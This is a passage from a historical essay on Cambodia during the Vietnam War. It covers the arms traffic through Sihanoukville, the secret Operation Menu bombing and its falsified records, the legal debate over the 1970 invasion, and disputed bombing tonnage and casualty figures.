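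He also allowed them to use the port. A CIA informant later reported that Sihanouk, on a visit to Beijing in November 1965, had agreed in principle to let Chinese arms through Cambodia. The informant said an agreement with the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, in mid-1966 set the amount at 20,000 tons. CIA analysts distrusted the informant because he kept revising his figures, but this one was close to the amount later found in shipping records.

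The Americans obtained those records in 1970. Mobley (2024), in *Cambodia’s Role in Shipping Arms to Communist Forces in South Vietnam, 1966–70*, uses the CIA's analysis of them to describe the route:

1. Chinese freighters docked at Sihanoukville, the first with arms in December 1966, and Cambodian officials unloaded them quickly.
2. Truck convoys under army supervision took the weapons to a depot at Kompong Speu, near the main road to Phnom Penh.
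3. Trucks carried them from the depot to the base areas along the South Vietnamese border.

A Phnom Penh trucking company called Hak Ly ran convoys to the border. The communist command for the South had set up the company as a front in July 1966, according to a North Vietnamese army history that Ahern cites. The Cambodian army took up to 10 percent of the supplies. According to another Vietnamese history, Hanoi paid the Cambodian government more than $50 million in port fees and transport charges.

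The Vietnamese also bought food in Cambodia, reportedly 55,000 tons of rice a year from the government and another 100,000 tons directly from farmers.

### How much did the port carry?

American intelligence agencies argued for years about how most weapons reached the southern half of South Vietnam. CIA analysts thought they came overland by the Ho Chi Minh Trail, while the American military command in Saigon thought they came through Sihanoukville. Their estimates of the arms and ammunition landed there differed widely.

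| Date of estimate | CIA | Military command |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1968, for 21 months of traffic | at least 1,600–1,700 tons, perhaps 7,000–8,000 | over 13,000 tons |
| Mid-1970, for December 1966 to April 1969 | 7,100 tons | 17,800 tons |
| After the CIA studied the shipping records | about 21,000 tons | |

Including other military supplies, the final total was 21,600 tons. A North Vietnamese history gives 21,400. The cargo included 222,000 individual weapons and 173 million rounds for rifles and light machine guns. The CIA traced about 18,000 tons to the base areas and found that only about 850 tons had reached them overland through Laos between 1966 and 1968.

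Over 29 months, 18,000 tons comes to about 20 tons a day. In a memorandum of July 1968, the CIA estimated that less than 7 tons a day of outside arms and ammunition were needed in the two southernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions. The port could have supplied almost three times that amount. But the CIA judged in the same memorandum that the shipments were going to Cambodian bases and were about the right size for Cambodia's own army.

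The CIA was wrong partly because it misjudged Sihanouk. Its analysts assumed that he would not risk his neutrality or an American attack, and that Hanoi would not depend on a port he could close at any time. But Hanoi still had the Trail, so it could use the port without depending on it. The analysts also demanded much stronger evidence of deliveries through the port than of overland deliveries south of Laos, about which they had almost no reports.

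They had some reason to be careful. Many early reports were false, and the first claims of an arms traffic came two years before it began. The military command also made mistakes, such as taking some grain shipments for weapons and counting weapons meant for the Cambodian army as deliveries to the Viet Cong. Its estimate of the total was still much closer than theirs.

Several participants told Ahern that sympathy for Sihanouk, or reluctance to see the war spread to Cambodia, had influenced the analysis. By the end of 1968, a visiting team from the CIA and other agencies accepted that parts of the Cambodian army were involved and that Sihanouk probably knew. The dispute over quantities lasted until the records arrived.

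### The turn of 1968 and 1969

Sihanouk publicly denied that the Vietnamese communists were using his country. Late in 1967 the United States sent him intelligence showing that they were. He complained in the press about the Viet Cong and asked Cambodia's international control commission to investigate, then withdrew the request. In November a CIA source claimed that Sihanouk had privately admitted allowing the arms traffic, "despite the risk of provoking American reprisals".

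By early 1968 Sihanouk also faced a rebellion in the north-east by Cambodian communists, the Khmer Rouge. He saw signs that the Vietnamese were helping them, and he seemed to US officials to be sincerely outraged. If he had tolerated the Vietnamese base areas to keep the Vietnamese from turning against him, he now had less reason to do so.

In 1969 Sihanouk moved back towards the United States, whose aircraft had begun secretly bombing the base areas in March. On 11 May he welcomed a return to full diplomatic relations. The same month Lon Nol, the country's leading general, suspended deliveries to the Vietnamese from the Kompong Speu depot. By summer Lon Nol headed a new, more right-wing government. The CIA's *Cambodian Problem* also dates the end of the supply agreement with China to early May.

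But Sihanouk had not changed sides for good. Deliveries from the depot resumed in early 1970, and in early March the CIA received a report that China had just asked him to let through another 20,000 tons. He may have intended to play the two sides against each other again.

Sihanouk was losing support at home. The army had lost its American aid in 1963, and some of its leaders disliked both communism and the Vietnamese. In October 1969 Cambodia, normally a rice exporter, had to import rice. The communists' purchases probably contributed to the shortage. A casino in Phnom Penh was reportedly supplying 10 percent of the government's revenue. CIA analysts had doubted an informant's reports of the casino income and the coming rice shortage, but he turned out to be right.

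### The coup of 18 March 1970

Sihanouk was abroad when the National Assembly voted to remove him on 18 March 1970. Power passed to Lon Nol, who closed the port to the communists and ordered the Vietnamese to leave the country.

Ahern attributes the coup to anti-communism and the traditional Cambodian dislike of the Vietnamese. But some of the men who took power had helped to run the arms traffic. Informants often named Lon Nol as a participant. Lieutenant Colonel Les Kosem, one of his key aides, had managed the deliveries and kept the records at home, and he later let the CIA copy them. The new leaders may have turned against a trade from which they had profited, but they almost certainly already knew about it.

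Sihanouk blamed the CIA for the 1970 coup, and in 1973 he published *My War with the CIA*. The evidence for this is weak. The historian Ben Kiernan found no evidence of CIA involvement in the events of 1970. In March 1969, Henry Kissinger told President Nixon that the agency had no secure, controlled access to any of the Cambodian officers in the arms trade. The agency doubted it could bribe them, partly because they were earning so much from the trade. After the coup, it had to hurry to set up an office in Phnom Penh.

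Early in March 1970, a senior CIA official was circulating an elaborate plan to improve spying on the Cambodian arms traffic. The coup soon made the plan unnecessary, and he would have had little reason to circulate it if he had known that a friendly government was about to take over. This suggests that the CIA did not expect the coup, but it does not prove it, because a few people elsewhere in the agency could have known more than he did.

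The case against parts of the American military is stronger. Kiernan thinks a good deal of evidence points to a role for sections of military intelligence and the Army Special Forces. Samuel Thornton, an American, claimed that the highest level of the US government was party to the plans, but Kiernan found nothing to corroborate this. Kiernan also concludes that Lon Nol had good reason to expect substantial American support once he acted. That expectation could have encouraged him even if nobody in Washington asked for a coup. The Cambodian plotters had enough motives of their own, and the public evidence does not show that they were following American orders.

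### Did the concessions buy peace?

Most of Cambodia escaped the war until 1970, six years after American planes began bombing Laos. Sihanouk's defenders can argue that his concessions made this possible. He could not expel the Vietnamese, and if he had invited the Americans in to do it, the fighting would have moved into his country.

Events after the coup support them. When Lon Nol confronted the Vietnamese, as few as 10,000 North Vietnamese soldiers routed his army and took or threatened 16 of Cambodia's 19 provincial capitals. The defeat is an imperfect test of Sihanouk's policy, because American and South Vietnamese troops also invaded the border region that spring, and the North Vietnamese had had years to establish themselves there with his permission. But it shows how little the Cambodian army could have done against the North Vietnamese.

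Sihanouk let one side move troops and munitions through his country, in breach of the Hague rules. By 1968 one CIA analyst thought the arms traffic invalidated any Cambodian claim to neutrality, whatever the tonnage. Sihanouk could not excuse it as private commerce, because his army supervised the convoys and kept some of the weapons. Because Cambodia was helping to supply one side, the other had less reason to respect its border.

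The critics have a stronger case about the port than about the base areas. Sihanouk's army could not clear the border, but he could have turned the ships away. Hanoi probably would not have gone to war with him over this, since it could send the weapons down the Trail instead, as it did after Lon Nol closed the port. But he might have lost the protection of China, on which he depended heavily after breaking with the United States. However, the Americans first bombed the base areas, which he had been least able to prevent.

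## The American attacks on Cambodian territory and the legal argument over them

American forces were crossing the Cambodian border before the B-52 raids of 1969. Under President Johnson, small teams scouted the base areas in an operation called Daniel Boone. Johnson otherwise let his commanders cross only in "hot pursuit" of enemy troops who fled over the border during a fight. Jespersen's *Cambodia at War* links the Daniel Boone raids to the deaths of scores of Cambodians in 1967. Before Johnson left office, his officials approved compensation for families who had lost relatives in American actions.

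General Creighton Abrams, who took over the American command in South Vietnam in 1968, wanted to bomb the base areas as well. Johnson refused, but Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, agreed within two months.

### Operation Menu

Abrams hoped to destroy the communist headquarters for the South, which he believed was just inside Cambodia, and to weaken the units that attacked Americans and then withdrew across the border. Nixon also wanted to answer a North Vietnamese offensive that began shortly after he took office and that he saw as a test of his resolve. He would have preferred to bomb North Vietnam itself, but the State Department warned that this would wreck the peace talks in Paris.

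Nixon's secretary of state, William Rogers, and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, both objected. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that they feared the reaction of Congress and the press. But *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2017) quotes Laird as saying, "I was all for hitting those targets in Cambodia, but I wanted it public."

The first raid sent 48 B-52s to a base area that planners called Breakfast. The magazine dates it to 18 March 1969, while Jespersen gives 13 March and 42 aircraft. The later date is probably right, because Nixon's chief of staff recorded the raid in his diary on the afternoon of 17 March in Washington, when it was already 18 March in Cambodia. The targets Lunch, Snack, Dinner, Supper and Dessert followed, and the campaign became Operation Menu. By May 1970 the B-52s had flown between 3,695 and 3,875 missions, depending on the source.

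The Air Force hid the raids by recording them as attacks on South Vietnam:

1. Planners chose a cover target in South Vietnam, near the real one. The crews attended a normal briefing on it, and then a commander on the Pacific island of Guam privately told the pilots and navigators that they would bomb Cambodia.
2. That afternoon a courier took the real coordinates to Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa air base in South Vietnam.
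3. At night the radar crews guided the bombers over the border and told them where to release their bombs.
4. Knight burned every paper that showed the real target. The report on the mission gave the coordinates of the cover target.

The Air Force could not leave the missions out of its records because it needed accurate figures for flying hours, fuel and bombs to reorder supplies. A few officials received the true reports through a separate channel, but the civilian head of the Air Force did not. Kissinger told a handful of congressional leaders about the missions.

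On 9 May 1969 the *New York Times* reporter William Beecher revealed that B-52s had bombed Cambodia. The FBI tapped officials' telephones to find his source, but the story attracted little attention. It resurfaced because Knight, a former Air Force officer, wrote to a senator in December 1972. He had objected to the false reports, failed to win promotion and left the service. The Pentagon was still concealing the raids in 1973, when it answered a Senate committee's request for records with a report that listed no B-52 attacks on Cambodia before May 1970. In July the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, admitted the earlier attacks.

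Laird then said he had approved separate reporting but not falsification. According to Time's *The World*, the committee soon released a secret memorandum of 20 November 1969 showing that he had approved false reports. General Earle Wheeler, the country's most senior officer during the raids, argued that nobody had intended to deceive, since the key commanders knew the truth. That might be a defense to a charge under military law, but it does not explain why the Pentagon gave the Senate false information four years later.

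Kissinger was delighted with the first raid, which set off more secondary explosions than expected, a sign that the bombs had hit ammunition or fuel. But the headquarters survived. The Americans landed a reconnaissance team at the site, and it came under such heavy fire that most of its members did not get out. Jespersen concludes that the campaign did little to hamper North Vietnamese operations in South Vietnam and drove their units deeper into Cambodia. The raids probably destroyed some supplies but did not close the base areas, which Nixon gave as his reason for invading a year later.

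### The invasion of spring 1970

Sihanouk's fall on 18 March 1970 removed one political obstacle to a ground attack. By late April North Vietnamese troops were advancing through eastern Cambodia, and Kissinger doubted that Lon Nol's government would last the year without help. Nixon had promised on 20 April to bring 150,000 more soldiers home from Vietnam, and Abrams feared for those who would remain if the base areas stayed in use. The first plan used only South Vietnamese troops. Nixon added Americans because he wanted a greater show of toughness.

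Nixon announced the operation on television on 30 April and called it an "incursion". He claimed that the United States had scrupulously respected Cambodia's neutrality until then, and did not mention that American B-52s had been bombing the country for thirteen months.

About 15,000 American and South Vietnamese troops took part in the opening attack. Nixon promised that the Americans would go no further than 21.7 miles into Cambodia and would leave by 30 June. The troops captured large stocks of weapons and supplies, which the administration presented as a success, but the communist leaders had left about a month earlier. The allies counted 11,369 enemy dead, but a CIA official said that number included civilians.

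General Westmoreland, by then the army's chief of staff, had warned Nixon that nobody could completely eliminate the base areas. The communists lost supplies and time, and American withdrawals continued. But the communists also moved further west, into parts of Cambodia where they had not fought before.

Accounts differ on whether Lon Nol wanted the invasion. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that his government welcomed it. Jespersen writes that nobody consulted or even informed him beforehand. The American mission in Phnom Penh learned of the invasion from Nixon's broadcast, and its head, Lloyd Rives, hurried to tell Lon Nol, who was unhappy and later complained of a violation of Cambodian territory. Both accounts may be accurate. Lon Nol had publicly appealed for foreign help in mid-April but did not invite this operation, so he could accept American support while resenting how it arrived.

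Students closed many American universities in protest. In December Congress banned ground troops in Laos and Cambodia but did not ban bombing.

### The air war until 15 August 1973

American bombers and fighter-bombers kept operating over Cambodia after the soldiers left. Richard Falk, a Princeton professor of international law who opposed the war, traced the expansion of the air campaign in the notes to *The Cambodian Operation and International Law* (Falk, 1971). In June 1970 the *New York Times* reported that aircraft were regularly flying far beyond the 21.7-mile limit. By August they were also supporting Cambodian troops in their own battles, although officials still described the raids as protection for Americans in Vietnam. That December Nixon demanded a much larger campaign, and Kissinger passed the order to his deputy, General Alexander Haig: "Anything that flies, on anything that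 moves."

Article 20 of the January 1973 peace agreement required foreign countries to stop all military activity in Cambodia and Laos and withdraw their forces, but it set no deadline. The administration resumed bombing in February. On the 8th, Kissinger met the ambassadors to South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in Bangkok, without including Secretary of State Rogers, and arranged for the embassies to coordinate the strikes in secret.

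The administration argued that the bombing would force Hanoi to accept a ceasefire in Cambodia. This assumed that Hanoi could deliver one, but by June the Khmer Rouge were expelling their remaining North Vietnamese advisers. The older argument, that the raids protected American ground troops in Vietnam, also no longer applied because those troops had left.

The House of Representatives voted in May to cut off money for combat in Cambodia. Both houses then extended the ban to Laos and Vietnam, as US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Cambodia 1973* recounts, and Nixon vetoed the bill. The Watergate scandal had left him too weak to resist for long, and at the end of June he accepted a compromise that let him continue the bombing until 15 August. About a week before the deadline, American aircraft bombed Neak Luong, a town held by Lon Nol's side. American officials blamed human or mechanical error,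 according to a State Department press summary.

Historians disagree about what the last months of bombing achieved. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the raids strengthened Lon Nol's position and gained him some time. Jespersen thinks they failed, because Lon Nol's troops kept deserting and his officers kept drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist. The two judgements are compatible, since Phnom Penh held out for another twenty months but its government did not improve.

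Kissinger later blamed the bombing ban for the failure of an American and Chinese attempt to broker a settlement. According to *Kissinger, China, Congress, and the Lost Chance for Cambodia*, supporters of the ban thought he was diverting attention from his own part in the bombing. The ban did mean that he could no longer offer to stop the bombing in negotiations. But the Khmer Rouge were winning, and Jespersen sees no sign that they would have settled for less than victory.

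### Did Sihanouk agree to the bombing?

*Sideswipe*, a reply to William Shawcross's critical book on Kissinger and Cambodia, argues that if Sihanouk agreed to Operation Menu, the Americans were helping a neutral country remove an invader. The reasoning is sound, but evidence that Sihanouk asked for help is hard to find.

The evidence that Sihanouk consented to the attacks comes mainly from January 1968. On the 3rd, he said he would not send his army against American troops who chased communists into the border jungle. NZPA-Reuter's *Cambodia Grants U.S. ‘Hot Pursuit’ Rights* adds that this was "in no way an invitation". According to Time, he also told an American journalist that he would not accept serious raids or bombing in populated border areas.

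Johnson then sent Chester Bowles, his ambassador to India, to Phnom Penh. Sihanouk told Bowles that he wanted the Americans to force the Viet Cong out and did not oppose hot pursuit in uninhabited areas. In places without Cambodians, he said, "I would shut my eyes." Nixon's defenders have relied on this remark ever since.

In the formal talks, by contrast, the head of the Cambodian delegation, Son Sann, demanded "flat assurances" against any further American or South Vietnamese intrusion, as Bowles reported on 12 January in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*. At one point Son Sann threatened to hold up the rest of the agreement over this demand. Bowles refused because he could not guarantee that there would be no incidents on the edge of a war. But he assured the Cambodians that the United States had no intention of infringing on their territory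 and said that hot pursuit was "not an issue", without mentioning bombing.

The two sides did not agree on hot pursuit, as the editorial commentary in the State Department papers confirms. In the joint communiqué, the United States promised to do everything possible to avoid acts of aggression against Cambodia. A few weeks later, American and South Vietnamese soldiers crossed the border during a firefight and, by Sihanouk's account, killed three Cambodians. According to Time's *Cambodia Border Incident*, Sihanouk was enraged and treated the crossing as a broken promise.

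Sihanouk was evidently willing to overlook some small ground actions in empty jungle, as long as he did not have to say so in public. The B-52 raids were different because they were planned, continued for fourteen months, and were not made in pursuit of anyone. They also began more than a year after his conversation with Bowles. Kissinger called the target areas "essentially unpopulated", but military planners had expected some Cambodian casualties.

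The Americans also did not act as if they had Sihanouk's agreement. In *Reactions to a US Course of Action*, dated 20 February 1969, the CIA's Office of National Estimates tried to predict how he would respond to attacks on the base areas, and concluded that much would depend on their location. Kissinger himself said that the administration firmly expected Cambodia or North Vietnam to protest the first raid, and had planned to acknowledge it once either did.

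Kissinger also argues that Cambodia never protested the bombing. The version of his memoir *White House Years* published in Time cites Sihanouk's public denials that raids were taking place. Sihanouk also restored diplomatic relations with the United States in June 1969, while the raids were in progress, which supports Kissinger's case. But Sihanouk's government protested to the United Nations more than a hundred times during Operation Menu about American violations of its territory and airspace, although it specifically mentioned B-52s only once, in November 1969.

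Jespersen explains the near-silence by arguing that a loud protest would have lost Sihanouk the American support he wanted as a counterweight to the Vietnamese. Jespersen finds no evidence that Sihanouk approved the raids. Unlike Souvanna Phouma in Laos, Sihanouk is not known to have authorised the bombing. The record shows at most that he tolerated it after it began.

### John Stevenson's defence of the invasion

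The American government did not rely on Sihanouk's consent when it defended the invasion of 1970. John Stevenson, the State Department's legal adviser, set out its position in a speech to New York lawyers that spring. His argument rests on the United Nations Charter, the treaty that forbids states to use force against each other but preserves their right to defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack. It runs roughly as follows:

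- North Vietnam had attacked South Vietnam, and since 1965 the United States had been helping the South in collective self-defence.
- North Vietnam was using Cambodia for that attack. Stevenson said that 60,000 of its soldiers had entered South Vietnam from there in 1969 alone, and that regiment-sized forces had prepared for three major offensives in the border bases.
- Cambodia had a duty to prevent this and was unable to.
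- The United States and South Vietnam could therefore attack the North Vietnamese forces on Cambodian soil, as long as they used no more force than the threat required.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Lawyers had long held that a belligerent could act if a neutral failed to stop the enemy from using its territory, and the American army taught this rule to its soldiers. According to *Neutrality*, an army training text, the injured side "may be justified in attacking those troops in neutral territory". The rule permits attacks only on the enemy's troops. The neutral state does not become an enemy, and its soldiers, towns and people are not targets.

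Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, informed the Security Council of the operation on 5 May, describing it as "restricted in extent, purpose and time" and confined to border areas that the Cambodian government no longer controlled. Stevenson said that he had considered bringing a complaint against North Vietnam to the Council instead, but soundings there had shown very little interest.

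### Falk's reply

Falk did not dispute that North Vietnam was violating Cambodian neutrality, but he denied that this gave the United States a right to invade. He judged the invasion by an American standard.

In 1837 British forces from Canada crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, by contrast, had existed for years. Ten days before the invasion, Nixon had felt secure enough about the war to promise a large withdrawal. When reporters asked about the contradiction, he said that the enemy's latest moves in Cambodia would have left the remaining 240,000 Americans in an untenable position.

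Webster's test is hard to apply in the middle of a war. A government at peace can fairly be asked why it had to strike that day, but an army already fighting from both sides of a border does not face a new emergency each time. Under the strictest reading, its opponent could withdraw a few kilometres after every attack and be safe until its next attack. Falk is more convincing when he points out that the United States had not allowed other countries to use Stevenson's argument. The precedents Stevenson cited were mostly brief incidents or cases of hot pursuit. Israel's raid on Beirut in December 1968 was far smaller than the invasion of Cambodia, and Falk doubted that an operation as large as the invasion could count as a minor exception to the Charter.

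He also questioned whether the force was proportionate to its purpose. Vice-President Spiro Agnew had listed "hospital complexes" among the things the troops would seize, which would be unlawful if he meant it literally. South Vietnamese soldiers looted the town of Kompong Speu, and a Cambodian major said that people there now feared them more than the Viet Cong. Several leading American strategists, including Thomas Schelling, wrote to the *New York Times* that the move into Cambodia "simply does not make sense". Their opinion does not settle the legal question, but an operation that gains little is harder to defend as necessary.

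Falk treated Stevenson's remark about soundings as close to an admission that the Americans had kept their complaint from the Security Council because they expected to lose. In 1961, when India seized the Portuguese colony of Goa, the American ambassador had told the Council that using force against another state and against its will was "clearly forbidden by the Charter". Stevenson could answer that the Council would never have acted against North Vietnam because the Soviet Union had a veto. That is very likely true, and it excuses the United States from waiting for the Council's protection, but not from explaining itself there before the attack.

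Falk pointed out an inconsistency in Stevenson's argument. Stevenson said he did not want to reargue whether the United States had entered the Vietnam War lawfully, but his case for the attacks on Cambodian territory depended on that entry being lawful, because only a lawful defence of South Vietnam could extend across the border. Falk remarked that a burglar does not become innocent by persisting. He also denied that Lon Nol's later support made the attacks lawful, citing Vidkun Quisling, who governed Norway for the Germans, as a warning against assuming that any government in office can speak for its country.

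### How the two arguments fit the Hague rules

The Hague Convention does not fully support either man's argument. Cambodia and North Vietnam had both broken it, but it does not settle how the other belligerent may respond. Stevenson therefore had to rely on older practice and the right of self-defence. Falk relied on the UN Charter, a later treaty that restricts force much more tightly than the governments of 1907 were prepared to.

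Stevenson's rule better describes how states at war behave, and it had respectable support before 1970, but it justifies much less than what the United States did. It could cover a short attack on a base from which troops were about to cross the border, but not easily the later bombing in support of Lon Nol's army far from South Vietnam. That bombing was intervention in a civil war and had to be justified by his consent instead. After January 1973, it no longer had even a link to American troops.

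Secrecy made the case for Operation Menu weaker still, although the targets were the same bases Stevenson described. The Charter requires governments to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. The United States reported the invasion within days but never reported the B-52 raids. It had also not warned Cambodia that it would attack unless the Vietnamese left, so Sihanouk had no chance to comply or seek help. In the talks with Bowles, he had asked for regular intelligence on communist positions and promised to pass it to the Control Commission and send his own troops. He also wanted the Commission's inspectors to have mobile teams and helicopters. These measures might well have failed, given the objections Bowles expected from the Soviet Union and Poland, but the Americans could not show that they had tried everything else first.

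False records also made it impossible for anyone outside the small circle who knew of the raids to judge whether the force was proportionate. When Yost called the American measures limited and Nixon spoke of scrupulous respect, other governments and most of Congress did not know about the previous year's raids. General Bruce Palmer, a senior commander in Vietnam, thought the raids were perfectly legitimate and complained that secrecy had forced the military to lie about them. Kissinger defended the secrecy by arguing that publicity would have obliged Sihanouk to protest and Hanoi to respond. That may be good diplomacy, but it is a poor legal argument, because a neutral's silence means little if the attacker kept the attacks secret so that the neutral would not have to protest.

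American lawyers still disagree about whether the operations were legal. *Fifty Years On* (2020) cites John Hart Ely, who considered the secret war unconstitutional because Congress had not approved it, and Timothy Guiden, who defended the 1970 invasion.

### From Cambodia to "unwilling or unable"

Long after the war, in a white paper on killing suspected terrorists with drones, the US Justice Department cited Stevenson's 1970 speech to argue that a government may follow its enemy into another country. The Cambodia Daily's *Bombing of Cambodia Cited to Defend US Drone Strikes* quotes the department's claim that it had found no legal authority for the view that such an attack could not be part of the original conflict.

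The newer doctrine allows a state to use force against an armed group in another country if that country's government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. The United States relied on it in September 2014, when it told the Security Council why it was bombing the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. The wording resembles Stevenson's, but neutrality law applies only in wars between states, as a later legal guide also called *Neutrality* notes. Because al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, unlike North Vietnam, were not states, the American government had to base the newer claim on self-defence alone.

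The doctrine was still disputed in 2025 and 2026. The United States and some of its allies accept it, while other governments object that it lets powerful states decide for themselves when a weaker one has failed. No treaty contains it, and the International Court of Justice has not adopted it. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the court declined to treat a government's failure to act against rebels in a remote border region as proof that it tolerated them.

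For a country in Cambodia's position, "unable" is a more dangerous standard than "unwilling". An unwilling government can change its policy, as Lon Nol did when he closed the port, but neither he nor Sihanouk could remove Vietnamese forces from the border. Stevenson's rule therefore protects a neutral country only if it is strong enough to expel whichever belligerent enters first, so weaker countries, which need the law more, lose its protection.

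Falk's rule would have preserved Cambodia's legal protection, but the Americans and South Vietnamese would have had to endure attacks from bases they could not attack in return. Few governments at war would accept that for long. A public warning with a deadline, followed by an attack only on the bases named in it, would have been fairer than the secret raids. Sihanouk's army would still have been too weak to clear the bases by the deadline, but he could at least have moved Cambodian villagers out of the way.

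## What the bombing did in both countries

American aircraft flew 580,000 bombing missions over Laos between 1964 and 1973, an average of about 177 a day over nine years, or one every eight minutes. Later writers often mistake missions for bombs. *Collateral Damage*, an economic study of the war's legacy in Laos by Riaño and Valencia Caicedo, refers to one bomb every eight minutes, and *The long-term causal effect of U.S. bombing missions on economic development* (Yamada and Yamada, 2021) refers to 580,000 bombs. Both figures greatly understate the bombing, because one mission usually dropped many bombs.

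The number of missions also depends on the counting rules. Yamada and Yamada started with the US Defense Department's 4.67 million records of air operations in the Vietnam War. They removed flights that attacked nothing or had no map coordinates, and still counted 900,065 missions over Laos. There were 707,834 in the south, where the Ho Chi Minh Trail ran, and 192,231 in the north. They do not explain why their total is so much higher than 580,000.

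The weight of the bombs is a better measure. The figures in the table come from *Making More Enemies than We Kill* (Owen and Kiernan, 2015).

| Target | Tons of American bombs |
|---|---|
| Europe, Second World War | 1.6 million |
| Pacific, Second World War | about 500,000, of which 160,000 on Japan |
| Korea, 1950–53 | 635,000, plus 32,000 of napalm |
| North Vietnam, 1961–72 | about 1 million |
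| South Vietnam, 1961–72 | about 4 million, plus 400,000 of napalm |
| Laos, 1964–73 | about 2 million |
| Cambodia, 1969–73 | about 500,000 |

About a ton of bombs fell on Laos for each of its roughly two million people. The political scientist Erin Lin notes in *A Look Behind the Book* that the bombs dropped on Cambodia weighed more than the country's entire population.

The Americans sometimes bombed Laos for reasons other than finding more targets there. High, Curran and Robinson (2014), in *Electronic Records of the Air War Over Southeast Asia*, found that bombing in one country often rose as it fell in another. They conclude that the number of available aircraft partly determined how much the Americans bombed. When President Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam in November 1968, the Air Force began Operation Commando Hunt, a large new campaign against the Trail in Laos. Pilots who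 could not reach their targets also reportedly dropped their bombs on the Plain of Jars because they could not land with them, though Yamada and Yamada treat these reports as anecdotal.

### The extra zero in the Cambodian figures

For several years, many writers believed that Cambodia had received more bombs than Laos. In 1989 the historian Ben Kiernan calculated a Cambodian total of 539,000 tons. In 2000 a newspaper reported more than two million tons, based on newly released Pentagon data. *Bombs Over Cambodia* (Owen and Kiernan 2007, first published in 2006) used the same data and put the total at 2.7 million. In 2008 the anthropologist Holly High suggested raising the total for Laos from two million tonnes to 5.7 million.

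High then examined the original files with computer scientists in Sydney. The Pentagon had recorded the air war in two databases, which used different rules for weight:

- In the one called CACTA, the weight column gave the weight of a single bomb, so High's team had to multiply it by the number of bombs dropped.
- In the one called SEADAB, the weight column already gave the total for all the aircraft on a mission. Every number in it ended in zero, which is very unlikely for real bomb loads. The team concluded that the whole column had an extra zero and divided it by ten.

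The corrected numbers matched totals that others had published, such as the tonnage of the Christmas bombing of North Vietnam in 1972. High explained the error to Kiernan in March 2010. In June, Kiernan and Owen withdrew the figure of 2.7 million tons for Cambodia and returned to about 500,000. High's minimum for Cambodia was 472,313 tons, and she also returned to the figure of two million tons for Laos.

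Owen and Kiernan were still puzzled in 2015 because an extra zero makes a number ten times too large, but their total had been only about five times too large. The error may have affected only one of the two databases. If each held half of a true total of 500,000 tons, the correct half would contribute 250,000 tons and the inflated half 2.5 million, for a total of 2.75 million, almost exactly what they had published. This calculation does not prove the explanation. Owen and Kiernan asked High's team to release its database so that others could check the correction.

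The lower figure may be somewhat too low because some records are missing or corrupted, and the military falsified others, as it did for Operation Menu. High thought the database probably underestimated the bombing but could not say by how much.

*The aerial bombing of Cambodia and the recovery of communities* (Lenhart, Norris and Ta, 2026) still gives the mistaken figure of 2.7 million tons, even though it has been corrected, and adds that this far exceeds everything the Allies dropped in the Second World War. The corrected figure is less than a quarter of what the United States alone dropped in that war.

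### How many people the bombs killed

According to The Phnom Penh Post, the historian David Chandler thinks nobody has reliable evidence of how many Cambodians the bombing killed. The published estimates differ greatly in what they are based on.

Kiernan's 1989 estimate of 50,000 to 150,000 deaths rests on accounts from survivors from many parts of Cambodia. The later mistake about tonnage does not affect it, because he had the lower total at the time. But he had to generalise to the whole country from the places where he had witnesses, and his upper limit is three times his lower one. The Phnom Penh Post notes that his book *The Pol Pot Regime* gives the 150,000 figure without a source.

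The demographer Marek Sliwinski estimated about 53,000 deaths, which is near the bottom of Kiernan's range. His figure includes soldiers, so the number of civilian deaths would be lower. Lenhart and colleagues also mention a 1995 claim that 600,000 people died. That would mean more than one death per ton of bombs in a largely rural country, and it would need much better evidence than anyone has offered. It is reasonable to believe that the bombs killed several tens of thousands of Cambodians, but the evidence is too weak for a more precise estimate.

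Owen and Kiernan also argue that more than 10 percent of the bombing was indiscriminate, because the database lists "unknown" targets for 3,580 sites and no target for another 8,238. A blank entry could also result from careless record-keeping. Survivors' accounts are better evidence that bombs fell on inhabited villages.

The figures for Laos are harder to interpret. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo write that the war killed 200,000 people, a tenth of the population, and wounded twice as many. These figures cover the whole war, including people killed by Lao and North Vietnamese soldiers on the ground, and Riaño and Valencia Caicedo do not explain how they were calculated.

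Another common figure is 50,000 killed or injured. An undated article, *Laos: Decades After America’s ‘Secret War’*, divides it into 30,000 casualties during the bombing and 20,000 from leftover bombs since then. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo, however, attribute all 50,000 to unexploded ordnance. They are probably right, since they used the Lao government's register of such accidents, which has 48,180 entries and goes back to the war years. If they are right, the 50,000 leaves out everyone killed by a bomb that exploded on impact, and the number of Lao killed in the air attacks themselves would be even less certain than the Cambodian number.

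### The people of the Plain of Jars

Bombing in northern Laos was heaviest in Xieng Khouang province, which contains the Plain of Jars. Yamada and Yamada found that 48 villages around the province's most heavily bombed point received 6.5 percent of the north's bombing, though they made up less than 1 percent of northern villages.

Much of what outsiders know about life on the Plain of Jars during the bombing comes from Fred Branfman, an American who learned Lao and worked with displaced villagers in the late 1960s. In 1972 he published their accounts in *Voices from the Plain of Jars*. The villagers described sheltering in caves and trenches by day and farming at night until they could no longer stay. They spoke in areas controlled by a government that depended on American aid, so they had little to gain by blaming American aircraft. Their accounts are good evidence of what the bombing was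 like, but not of how many people died, because Branfman could interview only those who had survived and escaped.

Riaño and Valencia Caicedo write that the war drove up to 300,000 people in Laos, about one in seven, from their homes. The bombing did not cause all of this displacement, because ground fighting also made people flee, as it did in the Hmong highlands.

In Cambodia, too, some communities left because of the air attacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *In call to cancel debt, Cambodia asks* describes how the inhabitants of Phum Saom K'ning, a village of the Jarai highland people, abandoned it to escape constant bombing. When the attacks ended in 1973, unexploded bombs lay all over the old site, and decades later a woman from the community had an accident with one there.

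### Did the bombing cut the Trail?

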